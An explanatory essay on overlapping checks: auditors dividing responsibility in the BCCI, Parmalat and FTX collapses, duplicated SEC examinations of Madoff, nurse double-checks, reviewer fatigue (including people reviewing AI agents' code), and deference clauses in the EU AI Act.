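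When several firms audit a US listed company, the lead auditor usually supervises the others. The firms can instead divide responsibility under *AS 1206*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), though CPA Practice Advisor (2022) reports that this is uncommon. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *CAQ Alert 2024-01* (2024), the standard is part of a package of changes for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024.

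A lead auditor that divides responsibility doesn't supervise the other firm. It gets written confirmation that the other firm is independent and properly licensed, and that firm must state that it followed the regulator's standards. The lead auditor names the other firm in its report and discloses how much of the group that firm audited, for instance as a percentage of total assets. In the model wording, the lead auditor's opinion on that part is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". A lead auditor that doubts the other firm's qualifications can't divide responsibility with it. It must examine the subsidiary itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or resign.

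ISA 600 thus makes one auditor responsible for the whole audit, while AS 1206 divides responsibility between two and requires the lead auditor to publish how it is divided. Under both, the lead auditor must make sure that somebody tests how the accounts fit together. Otherwise each firm could easily leave that to the other, as an engineer and a pharmacologist might each leave a stent's cracked coating to the other.

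An investor who reads an ISA 600 opinion can't tell how much of it rests on other firms' work. A report under AS 1206 discloses this, but a lead auditor that has publicly disclaimed responsibility for a subsidiary's audit has less reason to find out what is going on there.

### BCCI

Regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in July 1991 after its auditor reported large-scale fraud. Years earlier, its founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, had split the business into two main banks under a Luxembourg holding company. One bank was based in Luxembourg and the other, BCCI Overseas, in Grand Cayman. Ernst & Whinney audited the holding company and the Luxembourg bank, and Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank. For more than a decade, neither firm objected to not having the right to audit the whole group.

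BCCI's chief financial officer, Masihur Rahman, testified that he had insisted on two big audit firms as a safeguard because Abedi's structure worried him. But when one half of a bank lends to the other, the loan appears in both sets of books, and an auditor who sees only one set can't tell whether the two sets match.

Price Waterhouse audited the books in Grand Cayman, where much of the fraud took place. By 1986 it had found loans without proper paperwork. It had also found numbered accounts, and for most of them no local officer could correctly name the borrower or the official elsewhere who was responsible for monitoring the account. Ernst & Whinney audited the holding company and most of the rest of the bank, and had to take the Cayman figures largely on trust. Rahman said he had no access to the loan files and depended on the auditors to check them. The auditors often accepted what other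 managers told them about the same loans. Nobody outside the small circle running the fraud could follow money between the two halves of the bank.

In 1985 the Cayman bank's treasury reported losses of about $500 million, roughly equal to BCCI's entire capital. Managers blamed unauthorised trading by a junior officer. Price Waterhouse accepted this and didn't carry out the full review that might have exposed years of false bookkeeping. Ernst & Whinney learned of the losses only in February 1986 and lost confidence in the managers. That May it threatened to resign unless BCCI gave it the whole audit and improved its records. It later resigned without publicly explaining why, and Price Waterhouse became the sole group auditor from 1987. Having two firms had produced a useful disagreement, but the more trusting firm ended up auditing the whole bank.

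Having a single auditor didn't stop the fraud at BCCI. In its 1987 audit, Price Waterhouse found that BCCI had lent one shipping family $318 million, 23 percent of the bank's capital, on inadequate financial information, but the firm kept approving the accounts. It took its concerns to the Bank of England in early 1990, but that April it approved the 1989 accounts after the government of Abu Dhabi promised to cover the losses.

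Price Waterhouse was itself a network of 26 legally separate firms, and the British firm that signed the group opinion worked partly from written summaries by the others. The British firm knew that BCCI had lent heavily against shares in First American, a Washington bank that BCCI secretly controlled. The American firm, which audited BCCI's branches in the United States, apparently never learned of this. ISA 600's requirement that group auditors tell component auditors about related parties is meant for this kind of situation.

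Accountancy Age's *BCCI* (2006) reports that a British disciplinary body eventually fined Price Waterhouse £150,000, plus £825,000 in costs, because its Cayman office's audits for 1987 to 1989 hadn't properly disclosed BCCI's ties to ICIC, a related Cayman group. The firm replied, in another Accountancy Age article, that BCCI had deceived it, and that the disciplinary body hadn't found that it should have rejected the accounts. BCCI's managers and some of its customers did give the auditors false documents, which supports the firm's claim that it was deceived but doesn't explain why it kept signing the accounts after finding such poor records.

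BCCI's public supervisors had no better view of the whole bank than its auditors did. The journalist Blackhurst recounts that in 1982 the Bank of England tried to become BCCI's supervisor by getting it to incorporate in Britain, but Abedi refused. Luxembourg's regulator remained responsible for a bank run from London, and disliked the arrangement. Supervisors from eight countries did not form a joint group to oversee BCCI until 1987.

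Until 1987, BCCI's main problem was that neither auditor had the authority to examine the other's half. But an auditor can refuse the job, which a public agency usually can't. ISA 600 now requires an auditor to decline a group audit, or withdraw where the law allows, if the group's managers restrict access so severely that the auditor couldn't give an opinion. After 1987 the failure was different, because one firm had the whole audit, saw many of the warning signs and approved the accounts anyway.

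### Parmalat

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group with more than 200 companies in about 50 countries, collapsed in December 2003. It had claimed to hold €3.95 billion in cash and securities in a Bank of America account belonging to Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary. The account didn't exist, but it made up a large part of the group's reported total assets of about €10 billion.

Italian law required companies to change their main auditor every nine years so that a new firm would re-examine the books. Grant Thornton had audited Parmalat since 1990, and Deloitte replaced it as group auditor in 1999. *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* (Ferrarini and Giudici, 2005) sets out allegations that two partners at Grant Thornton's Italian firm knew about the fraud and feared that Deloitte would find it. They allegedly suggested creating Bonlat and moving fictitious assets into it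 from other offshore companies. Grant Thornton would audit Bonlat, so the most important subsidiary would stay with the old firm after the rotation.

Grant Thornton's evidence for the account included a forged document, dated 6 March 2003, that appeared to come from Bank of America. The CFO's *Parmalat* explains that Grant Thornton used it in auditing Bonlat's 2002 accounts, which then went into the group's accounts, which Deloitte audited. Late in 2003, under pressure from the Italian markets regulator, Grant Thornton wrote to the bank, which replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat, as quoted in Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*.

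Each auditor therefore had a document to support its conclusion. Grant Thornton had the forged confirmation, and Deloitte had accounts that another well-known firm had approved. Neither seems to have heard from the bank itself. Parmalat's new management, which sued both networks for damages, alleged that Deloitte did nothing to verify that Bonlat was a genuine company or that its money existed, according to The Independent. Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed* reports that a federal judge later dismissed three suits against Bank of America and Grant Thornton over the collapse, though he described a "massive fraud" that had overstated assets by more than $16 billion.

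If the claim about Deloitte is right, Parmalat is closer to a case of assumed coverage than BCCI is. Deloitte had some power to question Bonlat's assets, because it did so after the summer of 2003. Under pressure from the regulator, it reported that it couldn't vouch for the value of Bonlat's holding in a fund called Epicurum. This helped expose the fraud, but Parmalat had recorded the holding at €497 million, only about an eighth of the amount in the supposed bank account. The belief that Bonlat's accounts had been soundly audited was clearly false. It is harder to show that Deloitte did less because of that belief, which would require evidence of what its staff thought Grant Thornton had checked.

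In December 2002 an analyst at Merrill Lynch asked why Parmalat kept borrowing while its cash grew, since it paid more interest on its debts than it earned on the cash. He could see from the published accounts alone that this made little sense, so an auditor with access to the company had good reason to ask the bank about the cash.

If Deloitte had divided responsibility under AS 1206, its report would have named Grant Thornton and shown how much of the group's wealth sat in companies that the previous auditor was still checking, which might have alarmed investors. But the standard's main safeguard is a set of assurances from the other firm, and partners who were helping to hide a fraud would have given them. ISA 600 would have kept Grant Thornton's role out of the report but required Deloitte to look at how Grant Thornton had tested an obviously important balance. The Parmalat case suggests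 that supervision works better than dividing responsibility, as long as the lead auditor actually reviews the work.

### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled Alameda, a trading firm that borrowed from FTX. John Ray, the executive who took over, sorted the business into four groups in the *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022). He warned the court that he had no confidence in the asset figures because they were produced while Bankman-Fried was in charge.

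| Part of the business | Auditor | Reported assets, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| US exchange and related companies | Armanino | $1.4 billion |
| International exchange | Prager Metis | $2.3 billion |
| Alameda | No audited accounts found | $13.5 billion |
| Venture investments | No audited accounts found | $2.0 billion |

Armanino audited FTX's US companies. CryptoSlate's *Armanino defends its past FTX.US audits* quotes a senior figure at the firm, who defended that work and said the firm "never had a client relationship" with the international business or related companies. Prager Metis audited the international exchange and saw some information about its ties to Alameda. Neither firm audited Alameda, which reported far more assets than the two audited groups combined.

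The most dangerous feature of the business was Alameda's ability to borrow almost without limit from the international exchange. Prager Metis didn't need to be Alameda's auditor to ask about this, because American standards require auditors to pay special attention to dealings with related parties. The SEC's *In the Matter of Francis Decker, CPA* (2026) found that the auditors never understood the arrangement and so never evaluated it. The SEC blamed their lack of competence, starting with the lead partner, Decker, who didn't know the basic terminology of crypto trading. Decker settled without admitting or denying the findings and accepted a two-year suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Hands FTX Auditor Two-Year Suspension Over ‘Negligent’ Work* (2026).

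Nothing in the regulator's account suggests that Prager Metis asked fewer questions because it was relying on Armanino. The FTX case therefore resembles that of the egg farms, where private auditors looked but missed the danger. Francine McKenna, quoted in Going Concern's *If There Was a PCAOB In the Metaverse*, still called the use of two firms the first red flag that readers of the reports should have noticed. A single firm auditing both exchanges might have been warier, but it still wouldn't have audited Alameda.

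ISA 600 and AS 1206 offer little help here, because both start from accounts that cover a whole group. Each FTX audit opinion covered one group of companies, and Bankman-Fried controlled the others separately. No lead auditor had to sign for the business as a whole, so no one had to explain why its largest part had no auditor. An investor who saw two clean opinions could easily have thought they covered everything that mattered.

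### When two firms sign together

A *joint audit* also uses two firms, but both sign one opinion on the whole company. According to *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), France has required joint audits since 1984 for listed companies that publish group accounts. Denmark required them for all listed companies from 1930 to 2005. Seventeen African countries with a common system of company law appear to require them too, and some other countries require them only in certain industries.

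*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents an economic model in which two audit firms working together can do worse than one, contrary to the usual argument for joint audits. The paper measures quality by the precision of the evidence, meaning how closely it pins down the company's true position. Both firms benefit from whatever evidence either one gathers, so each is tempted to leave the work to the other, like the checkers who relax in the earlier examples. If one firm alone would have gathered ten units of evidence, but two firms gather six and three, the joint audit has one unit less.

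Deng and colleagues found that this problem arises when a big audit firm works with a small one. This is awkward for reformers, because such pairings are an obvious way to help smaller firms compete. The result is theoretical, so it shows how joint audits could do harm but not how often they do.

The European Commission considered making joint audits compulsory but decided against it, partly because Denmark had dropped its own requirement and partly because of responses to a consultation. Denmark's repeal doesn't show that joint audits made Danish accounts worse, since a government may repeal a rule because it costs too much.

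France allows a more direct comparison. Researchers can't observe audit quality, so they often look at *discretionary accruals*, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates rather than on cash received or paid. Unusually large accruals may mean that managers are manipulating the figures and the auditor is allowing it. In the S&P Europe 350, an index of large companies, French companies have about the same level of discretionary accruals as the others. They may do slightly worse on another measure, how often companies just beat an earnings target. Doing so very often raises the suspicion that managers adjusted the figures to reach the target.

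These results don't support the claim that compulsory joint audits clearly improve accounts, at least among very large companies, but they aren't strong evidence of harm either. France differs from its neighbours in much more than its audit rules, and a company can have large accruals for honest reasons. Either measure could also miss a rare, enormous fraud like Parmalat's, the kind many people would most want a second auditor to catch.

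Supporters of joint audits reply that critics overlook auditors' cognitive biases. Mazars' *Joint Audit & quality* presents a 2021 study by Oliver Marnet, who argues that a second firm can reduce such bias. An auditor who has formed a view of a company tends to look for evidence that confirms it, and a colleague from another firm may be readier to question that view. Mazars' *Joint Audit* adds that two auditors are in a stronger position to challenge a company's managers, and that real scepticism comes when they compare notes and check each other's work. Mazars promotes joint audits and would gain business from them, but the argument about bias deserves to be taken seriously.

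Mazars also says that in practice the audit firms absorb the extra cost. That may reassure companies, but it weakens the argument about quality, because a firm that earns nothing more for reviewing its partner's work has a reason to keep the review short.

Supporters' best argument for joint audits is that both firms answer for the whole company. At BCCI each firm had only its own half, so we can learn little from that fraud about how a joint audit would have worked. Joint auditors would both have had reason to demand the Cayman books, and their different views of BCCI's managers in 1986 would have mattered more, since the company couldn't have published a joint opinion without both signatures. The benefit disappears if the two firms divide the subsidiaries and barely look at each other's work. And if one firm refuses to sign but the company can carry on with the more trusting one, as BCCI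 did, the other's doubts may change very little.

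## Duplicated checks and reviewer fatigue

In 2004 and 2005, two offices of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined Bernard Madoff's investment firm on much the same suspicions, and neither knew about the other's examination. Madoff was running a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The Washington office was acting on a hedge fund manager's complaint. The New York office had found emails at another firm in which employees doubted Madoff's account of his trading.

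In May 2005 Madoff told the New York team about the Washington examination. Washington hadn't entered the examination in the SEC's tracking system, a routine omission in that group, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). In June Washington sent New York its papers, but no summary of what it had concluded or what was still unresolved.

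Both teams looked mainly for front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders, although their sources had raised the possibility that Madoff wasn't trading at all. Both caught him in contradictions but accepted his implausible explanations. The SEC's inspector general told the Senate that the agency never verified Madoff's trades through an independent third party in any of its three examinations and two investigations of his advisory business (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The Washington team drafted a request for trading data to the National Association of Securities Dealers but never sent it because the data would take too long to review. In the other examination, an assistant director asked a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades. It replied that his account had shown no activity during the period in question. The assistant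 director didn't follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.

Both teams missed the fraud because they relied on what Madoff told them, and a third team working the same way would probably have missed it too. This wasn't a case of assumed coverage, because neither team could have counted on the other before May 2005.

Some second checks add little because the examiners share a source, because the reviewer trusts the first check, or because the reviewer is tired. The remedy depends on the cause. Examiners who share a source need another source, a trusting reviewer shouldn't see the first result, and a tired reviewer needs fewer reviews.

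### What a repeat look can catch

Looking at the same evidence again can sometimes help. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, asked 20 students to find a T among Ls on 300 displays, half of which contained a T. Each display appeared twice, mixed in with the others. If a student's misses are random, the two looks work like checks by two independent people, but a student who can't find a certain T will miss it both times.

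The students' misses were almost entirely random, so a second look caught most of what the first had missed. But the students were looking at clear white letters on a plain grey background, and tumours and weapons are often harder to see.

Li and colleagues also give a formula for separating the two kinds of miss. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the miss rates on the first and second looks, and *P*₁₂ the share of targets missed both times. If nothing changes between the looks, the share of targets that the searcher can't find is

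(*P*₁₂ − *P*₁ × *P*₂) / (1 − *P*₁ − *P*₂ + *P*₁₂)

If a reviewer misses 10 percent of problems on each look and 4 percent on both, that reviewer would miss about 3.6 percent of problems every time, assuming the other misses are independent. More looks by the same person won't bring the miss rate below that. In the Madoff case, nearly all of the problem was of this kind, because anyone who asked Madoff whether his trades were real would get the same answer.

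### Nurses who check each other

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out what the patient should get without hearing the first nurse's conclusion. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking, "This is five millilitres, isn't it?"

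For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check on 36 of them (1 percent), a primed check on 92.5 percent, and an incomplete check or none on the rest. Among these doses, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the margin of error was from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

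When the hospital didn't require a double-check, nurses still did one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error on those doses were 29 percent lower. A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt and can tell a colleague where to look. The nurses who ask may also be more careful, and these explanations are hard to separate in an observational study.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) cites an earlier trial that found 2.98 errors per thousand doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of about 29 percent. An independent second checker who missed only 10 percent of errors would have reduced the rate to about 0.3.

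Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and rated three of them as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* agreed that good studies were lacking but defended judicious use of independent checks. That reply is fair because Westbrook's 36 independent checks are too few to settle whether such checks work, though the research does give good reason to doubt primed ones.

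Nurses can also leave the step that contains the error out of a double-check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could still have caught, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step and passed it. In the other 15, the check apparently didn't cover that step. A hospital that counts signatures would have trouble telling these two failures apart, or telling either from a good check.

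### Looking for something rare

Reviewers also miss more when there is seldom anything to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this. Radiologists missed 30 percent of cancers in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but 12 percent of the same cases in a set where it was common, according to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011).

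Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, while their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Both may be right, but a reviewer who doesn't expect to find a problem needs different help from one whose mind is wandering.

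The laboratory figures may overstate the problem in real workplaces. The effect was larger when researchers told people after every image whether they had been right, and most inspectors and auditors find out later or never. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that journals are less likely to publish weak results.

A second checker sees faults less often than the first. If 1 in 100 files has a fault, and the first checker catches 90 percent of the faults and removes those files, only about 1 in 1,000 of the files that reach the second checker is faulty. The second checker therefore has even more reason to expect nothing, and may miss a larger share of faults than the first did with the same skill and effort. This prediction is an extrapolation, because few experiments have tested targets that rare.

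Pairing people up doesn't necessarily help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tested. Having two people search together didn't improve detection. Detection improved only when they inserted short bursts of images with many targets and told people how they had done, but this also produced more false alarms. Two people who read the same images separately may do better than two who search together. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which adding extra images with known cancers didn't improve detection over double screening.

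### Tired inspectors and tired factories

Inspectors' workloads affect what they report. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, by Ibanez and Toffel, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited 3.2 percent fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. If that compounds, the sixth restaurant of the day gets about 15 percent fewer citations than if it had been inspected first. Citations also fell by 5.1 percent when an inspection threatened to run past the end of the shift, probably as much because inspectors wanted to go home as because they were tired. Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with bad results, so boredom or low expectations may play a part too.

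In the clothing industry, "audit fatigue" usually refers to the factories rather than the auditors. Brands send auditors to check for child labour, unpaid overtime and unsafe conditions, and a factory that supplies ten brands may face ten sets of questions. Jaeger (2023), in *How Many Social Audits Are Enough?*, surveyed 2,755 factories, all certified by the organization WRAP, and 525 factories in 32 countries replied. In 2022, 46 percent of the respondents had three to five social audits and nearly a quarter had six or more. About 2 percent had at least sixteen, or roughly one every three weeks. Three-quarters said that at least one brand insisted on its own audit. Jaeger works for WRAP, which would benefit if brands accepted its certificates instead.

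The International Trade Centre's *Navigating the Regulatory Landscape* (2024) warns that factories under this pressure may treat audits as a routine to rush through, and sometimes resort to fraud. It also acknowledges that the effect of audit frequency on results needs more research. The report promotes a shared assessment that many brands accept, and was written jointly with the organisation that runs it. Among participating factories, the average number of audits fell from 3.1 in 2021 to 2.7 in 2023, but average certifications rose from 2.3 to 2.5, offsetting about half of the fall.

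*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2015) analysed nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. They also reported fewer when the supplier was paying, as Human Rights Watch notes in its account of social audits. In Jaeger's survey, 68 percent of factories paid the full audit fees. A brand that orders another audit may therefore get an auditor who has visited the factory before, is paid by it and asks the usual questions. Rest would help tired auditors, but many factories would still be paying for their own audits.

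### People who review AI's work

Software teams usually require someone to approve a proposed change, called a pull request, before it goes into the program. AI agents can now produce these requests much faster than people can read them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' code across 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22 percent fewer comments on particular lines. Requests also waited several times longer for a review.

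The study found that the change in approval rates followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, and that approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. The typical request didn't get smaller either. These findings make it less likely that better code from the agents explains the change. Even so, a reviewer might learn which of an agent's changes are safe and sensibly spend less time on them. Approval rates don't show whether more bugs got through, so the evidence for declining scrutiny is stronger than the evidence for declining safety.

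Developers report both fatigue and misplaced trust. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), they described a growing review burden, fatigue, and reviews that were shallow or didn't happen. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), about a quarter of the reviewers surveyed called low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers a major problem. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of developers' public comments, quotes one who warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Some reviewers instead distrust AI code. The analysis proposes that their suspicion leads to deeper and more effective reviews, but also slower ones, which are hard to sustain when the queue keeps growing.

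Giving reviewers more material doesn't necessarily help either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people given a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors that greatly affected the result. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some users described long exchanges with an AI in which they hardly thought about the content. Others deliberately checked less when little was at stake, which is a reasonable use of limited time. An employer who measures oversight by hours logged or buttons clicked can't tell these two groups apart.

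### Four questionnaires

Suppose a software company has to answer questionnaires from a regulator, an auditor, an insurer and a large customer. Each contains 100 questions, of which 60 appear in all four questionnaires and 40 appear in only one. The company writes 400 answers to 220 different questions, so 180 are repeats. If an answer takes ten minutes to write and five to read, the company spends 30 hours writing repeats and the reviewers spend 15 hours reading them.

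The company will probably copy its answers from one form to the next. That saves time, but four copies of one employee's answer are still one piece of evidence. If different employees answered separately, their answers might contradict each other, but someone would have to compare the forms to notice.

Extra readings can catch some kinds of fault better than others. The table is based on three assumptions: an attentive reader misses 30 percent of visible mistakes, such as an answer that contradicts the one before it; a tired reader misses 60 percent; and the readers' misses are independent.

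| Fault in a shared answer | One reader misses it | All four miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible mistake, attentive readers | 30% | 0.8% |
| Visible mistake, tired readers | 60% | 13% |
| False claim that nothing in the form contradicts | 100% | 100% |

Repeated checks are quite good at catching visible mistakes, even when reviewers are tired, provided that whoever spots a mistake tells the others. But they are useless for detecting a false claim, such as a company's statement that it tests its backups every month when it doesn't. A fifth reader won't find out, but someone who asks for the test records might.

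The four organisations could instead share one set of answers to the 60 common questions and have two people read them separately. Two attentive readers would both miss a visible mistake 9 percent of the time. The second reading takes 5 of the reviewers' 15 hours, leaving 10 hours to check answers against the company's records, enough for six checks at 90 minutes each. If the reviewers choose the six at random, they have a 10 percent chance of finding a single false answer among the 60. They can improve those odds by choosing answers that matter or look doubtful. The company also saves 30 hours of writing.

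Merging shared questions only works if they mean the same thing. "Do you test your backups?" may refer to the whole company on one form and to a single product on another, so merging those two questions would save an answer but lose some information.

### Which duplicates to keep

A second review of the same evidence is worth keeping when a miss would have serious consequences and the first reviewer's misses are mostly random slips, as with the letters on a plain background. The second reviewer should still work separately, without seeing the first result. Regulators can arrange this by exchanging files before they exchange conclusions, but it takes some discipline. The nurses in Westbrook's study were required to double-check but hardly ever did so independently.

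A different method can help even when the evidence is the same. The employees whose emails reached the SEC had used public information to work out that Madoff couldn't be trading on an options exchange, because the exchange's volume was too low. They didn't need his records to make this comparison, which the examiners hadn't made.

When the subject of a check might be lying, the best reason for a second check is to get different evidence. After the fraud came to light, consultants for the SEC Office of Inspector General repeated parts of the two examinations using independent trading data and showed that such data would have exposed the scheme. They recommended that examiners always verify a sample of transactions with a third party, and the SEC's examinations office agreed. The SEC's Washington office had rejected that step in 2004 as too time-consuming, although the SEC went on to examine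 the same firm a second time.

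## AI laws that accept another law's check in place of their own

When two laws require the same check, the simplest fix is for legislators to drop one with a deference clause. The European Union's AI Act has several of these clauses because the AI systems it covers are often parts of products that older laws already regulate.

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Most of its duties fall on the *provider*, the party that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and some fall on the *deployer*, the party that uses it. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it.

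The EU AI Act treats some systems as high-risk because of what they do, such as screening job applicants, and others because they are part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Annex I sorts these products into two lists. Products in Section A must satisfy both the Act and their own product law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, and product law is left to incorporate its requirements.

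The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed these arrangements from 27 July 2026. It also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and to 2 August 2028 for those in products. According to its preamble, this was because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. The delay matters here because some of the Act's deference to other laws also depends on new rules arriving on time.

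### Where product law protects equally well

New Article 2(13) allows the EU to limit individual AI Act duties for AI in Section A products. The operative text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets two conditions. The product law's requirements must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act duty does, and the limit must not reduce the AI Act's overall protection.

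The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to establish this. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt detailed rules, called *delegated acts*, that say which duties it is limiting and for which systems. The European Parliament and the Council of national governments then have three months to object, and either can block the rules or extend the period by another three months. Rules adopted on the last permitted day might therefore take effect only in February 2028, six months before the duties they limit begin to apply.

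A delay by the Commission in adopting a limit would do little harm to safety. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that manufacturers must satisfy both laws until the Commission adopts the limit, so they would have duplicate work in the meantime, but the public would keep both sets of protections.

A hasty finding of equivalence would be worse. Both the AI Act and medical device law require a quality management system (a set of written internal procedures), so someone comparing only the headings could call the two duties equivalent. But the AI Act's version includes procedures for collecting and labelling data, which device law doesn't specify. Article 2(13) lets the Commission drop the overlapping part and keep the part on data, but doing so requires its staff to compare the laws line by line, which the deadline does not encourage.

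The preamble is also in two minds about how much overlap there is. It says the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", which, taken literally, would leave nothing for Article 2(13) to limit. The statement is probably close to true for biased data and attacks on models, and less true for paperwork. Duties on documentation are therefore the safest candidates for a limit, but the clause also reaches the requirements on training data and human oversight. (It doesn't reach the deployer's main duties, in Article 26.)

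The comparison is between what the two laws require, not what anyone examines under them. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official technical standards. The manufacturer keeps that option after adding a high-risk AI component, provided the standards also cover the AI requirements. So even if the product law repeats the AI law's wording exactly, outsiders might never test the system.

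### Cybersecurity

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks, including some that ordinary software doesn't face. For example, an attacker might corrupt a model's training data, or alter an image slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law from 2024, sets security requirements for most products with digital elements. Under the AI Act's new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Legislators copied this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act into the AI Act to make it easier to find.

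Under this clause, the manufacturer must show that the other law covers the risk. It does so in its declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the product meets the law. Each product needs this declaration before it goes on sale. The AI Act defers to the other law only to the extent that the declaration covers the AI Act's own cybersecurity requirements. If the manufacturer hasn't shown this coverage, it can't use the clause, and the AI Act's requirement still applies.

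The drafting is hard to fault, because the law accepts the other law's check only as far as the evidence supports it. The weakness is that the manufacturer supplies that evidence. Suppose a lift uses a camera to avoid closing its doors on people. The manufacturer's engineers might encrypt its connection, fix the known software flaws and arrange secure updates, but never test whether a printed pattern on a coat can hide the wearer from the camera. If the manufacturer still declares that the lift meets the AI Act's requirement, an official who reads the declaration will see nothing wrong.

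The clause applies only to cybersecurity, so the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply. That helps, but the line between cybersecurity and robustness can depend on intent. A coat that hides its wearer from a detection system counts as an attack if someone designed it to do so, and as a robustness failure if it is an ordinary coat. The teams testing for cybersecurity and robustness could each leave the problem to the other.

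Medical devices get nothing from this clause, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them.

### AI inside very large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to society, and do so again before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit.

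Regulation 2026/1744 describes these assessments and audits as the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems built into such platforms. The phrase appears only in the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, so platforms must still meet all their AI Act obligations. The Commission looks at the assessments and audits first, but its AI Office, which supervises these systems, can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

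No one has to show by any deadline that a DSA assessment covers what the AI Act would require. The platform writes the assessment, an auditor paid by the platform reviews it, and the Commission staff who enforce the DSA may, but don't have to, ask the AI Office for an opinion. If the platform decides that a new feature isn't critical, the first assessment could be done as late as a year after launch. If the assessment is late or superficial, the fallback is a later investigation.

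The two laws also require companies to assess different things. Suppose a large professional network adds a tool that ranks job applicants. A DSA assessment might consider whether the network as a whole spreads discrimination. The AI Act requires the provider to examine the data behind this particular tool and document how accurate it is, and a competent DSA report could omit both the data and the accuracy.

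A confidentiality provision makes this harder to notice. According to the preamble, officials may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. AI Office staff can read the public version of a platform's assessment, but platforms may remove confidential material from it. A similar barrier existed between BaFin and FREP, the two German bodies that supervised Wirecard's accounts, but those were separate organisations, whereas both teams here work for the Commission.

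### Machinery

The new regulation moved only one product group, machinery, from Section A to Section B. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to a robot arm or an industrial press. Instead, the Commission must use delegated acts to add matching health and safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own requirements would have started to apply. According to the preamble, the date is meant "to avoid a legal gap".

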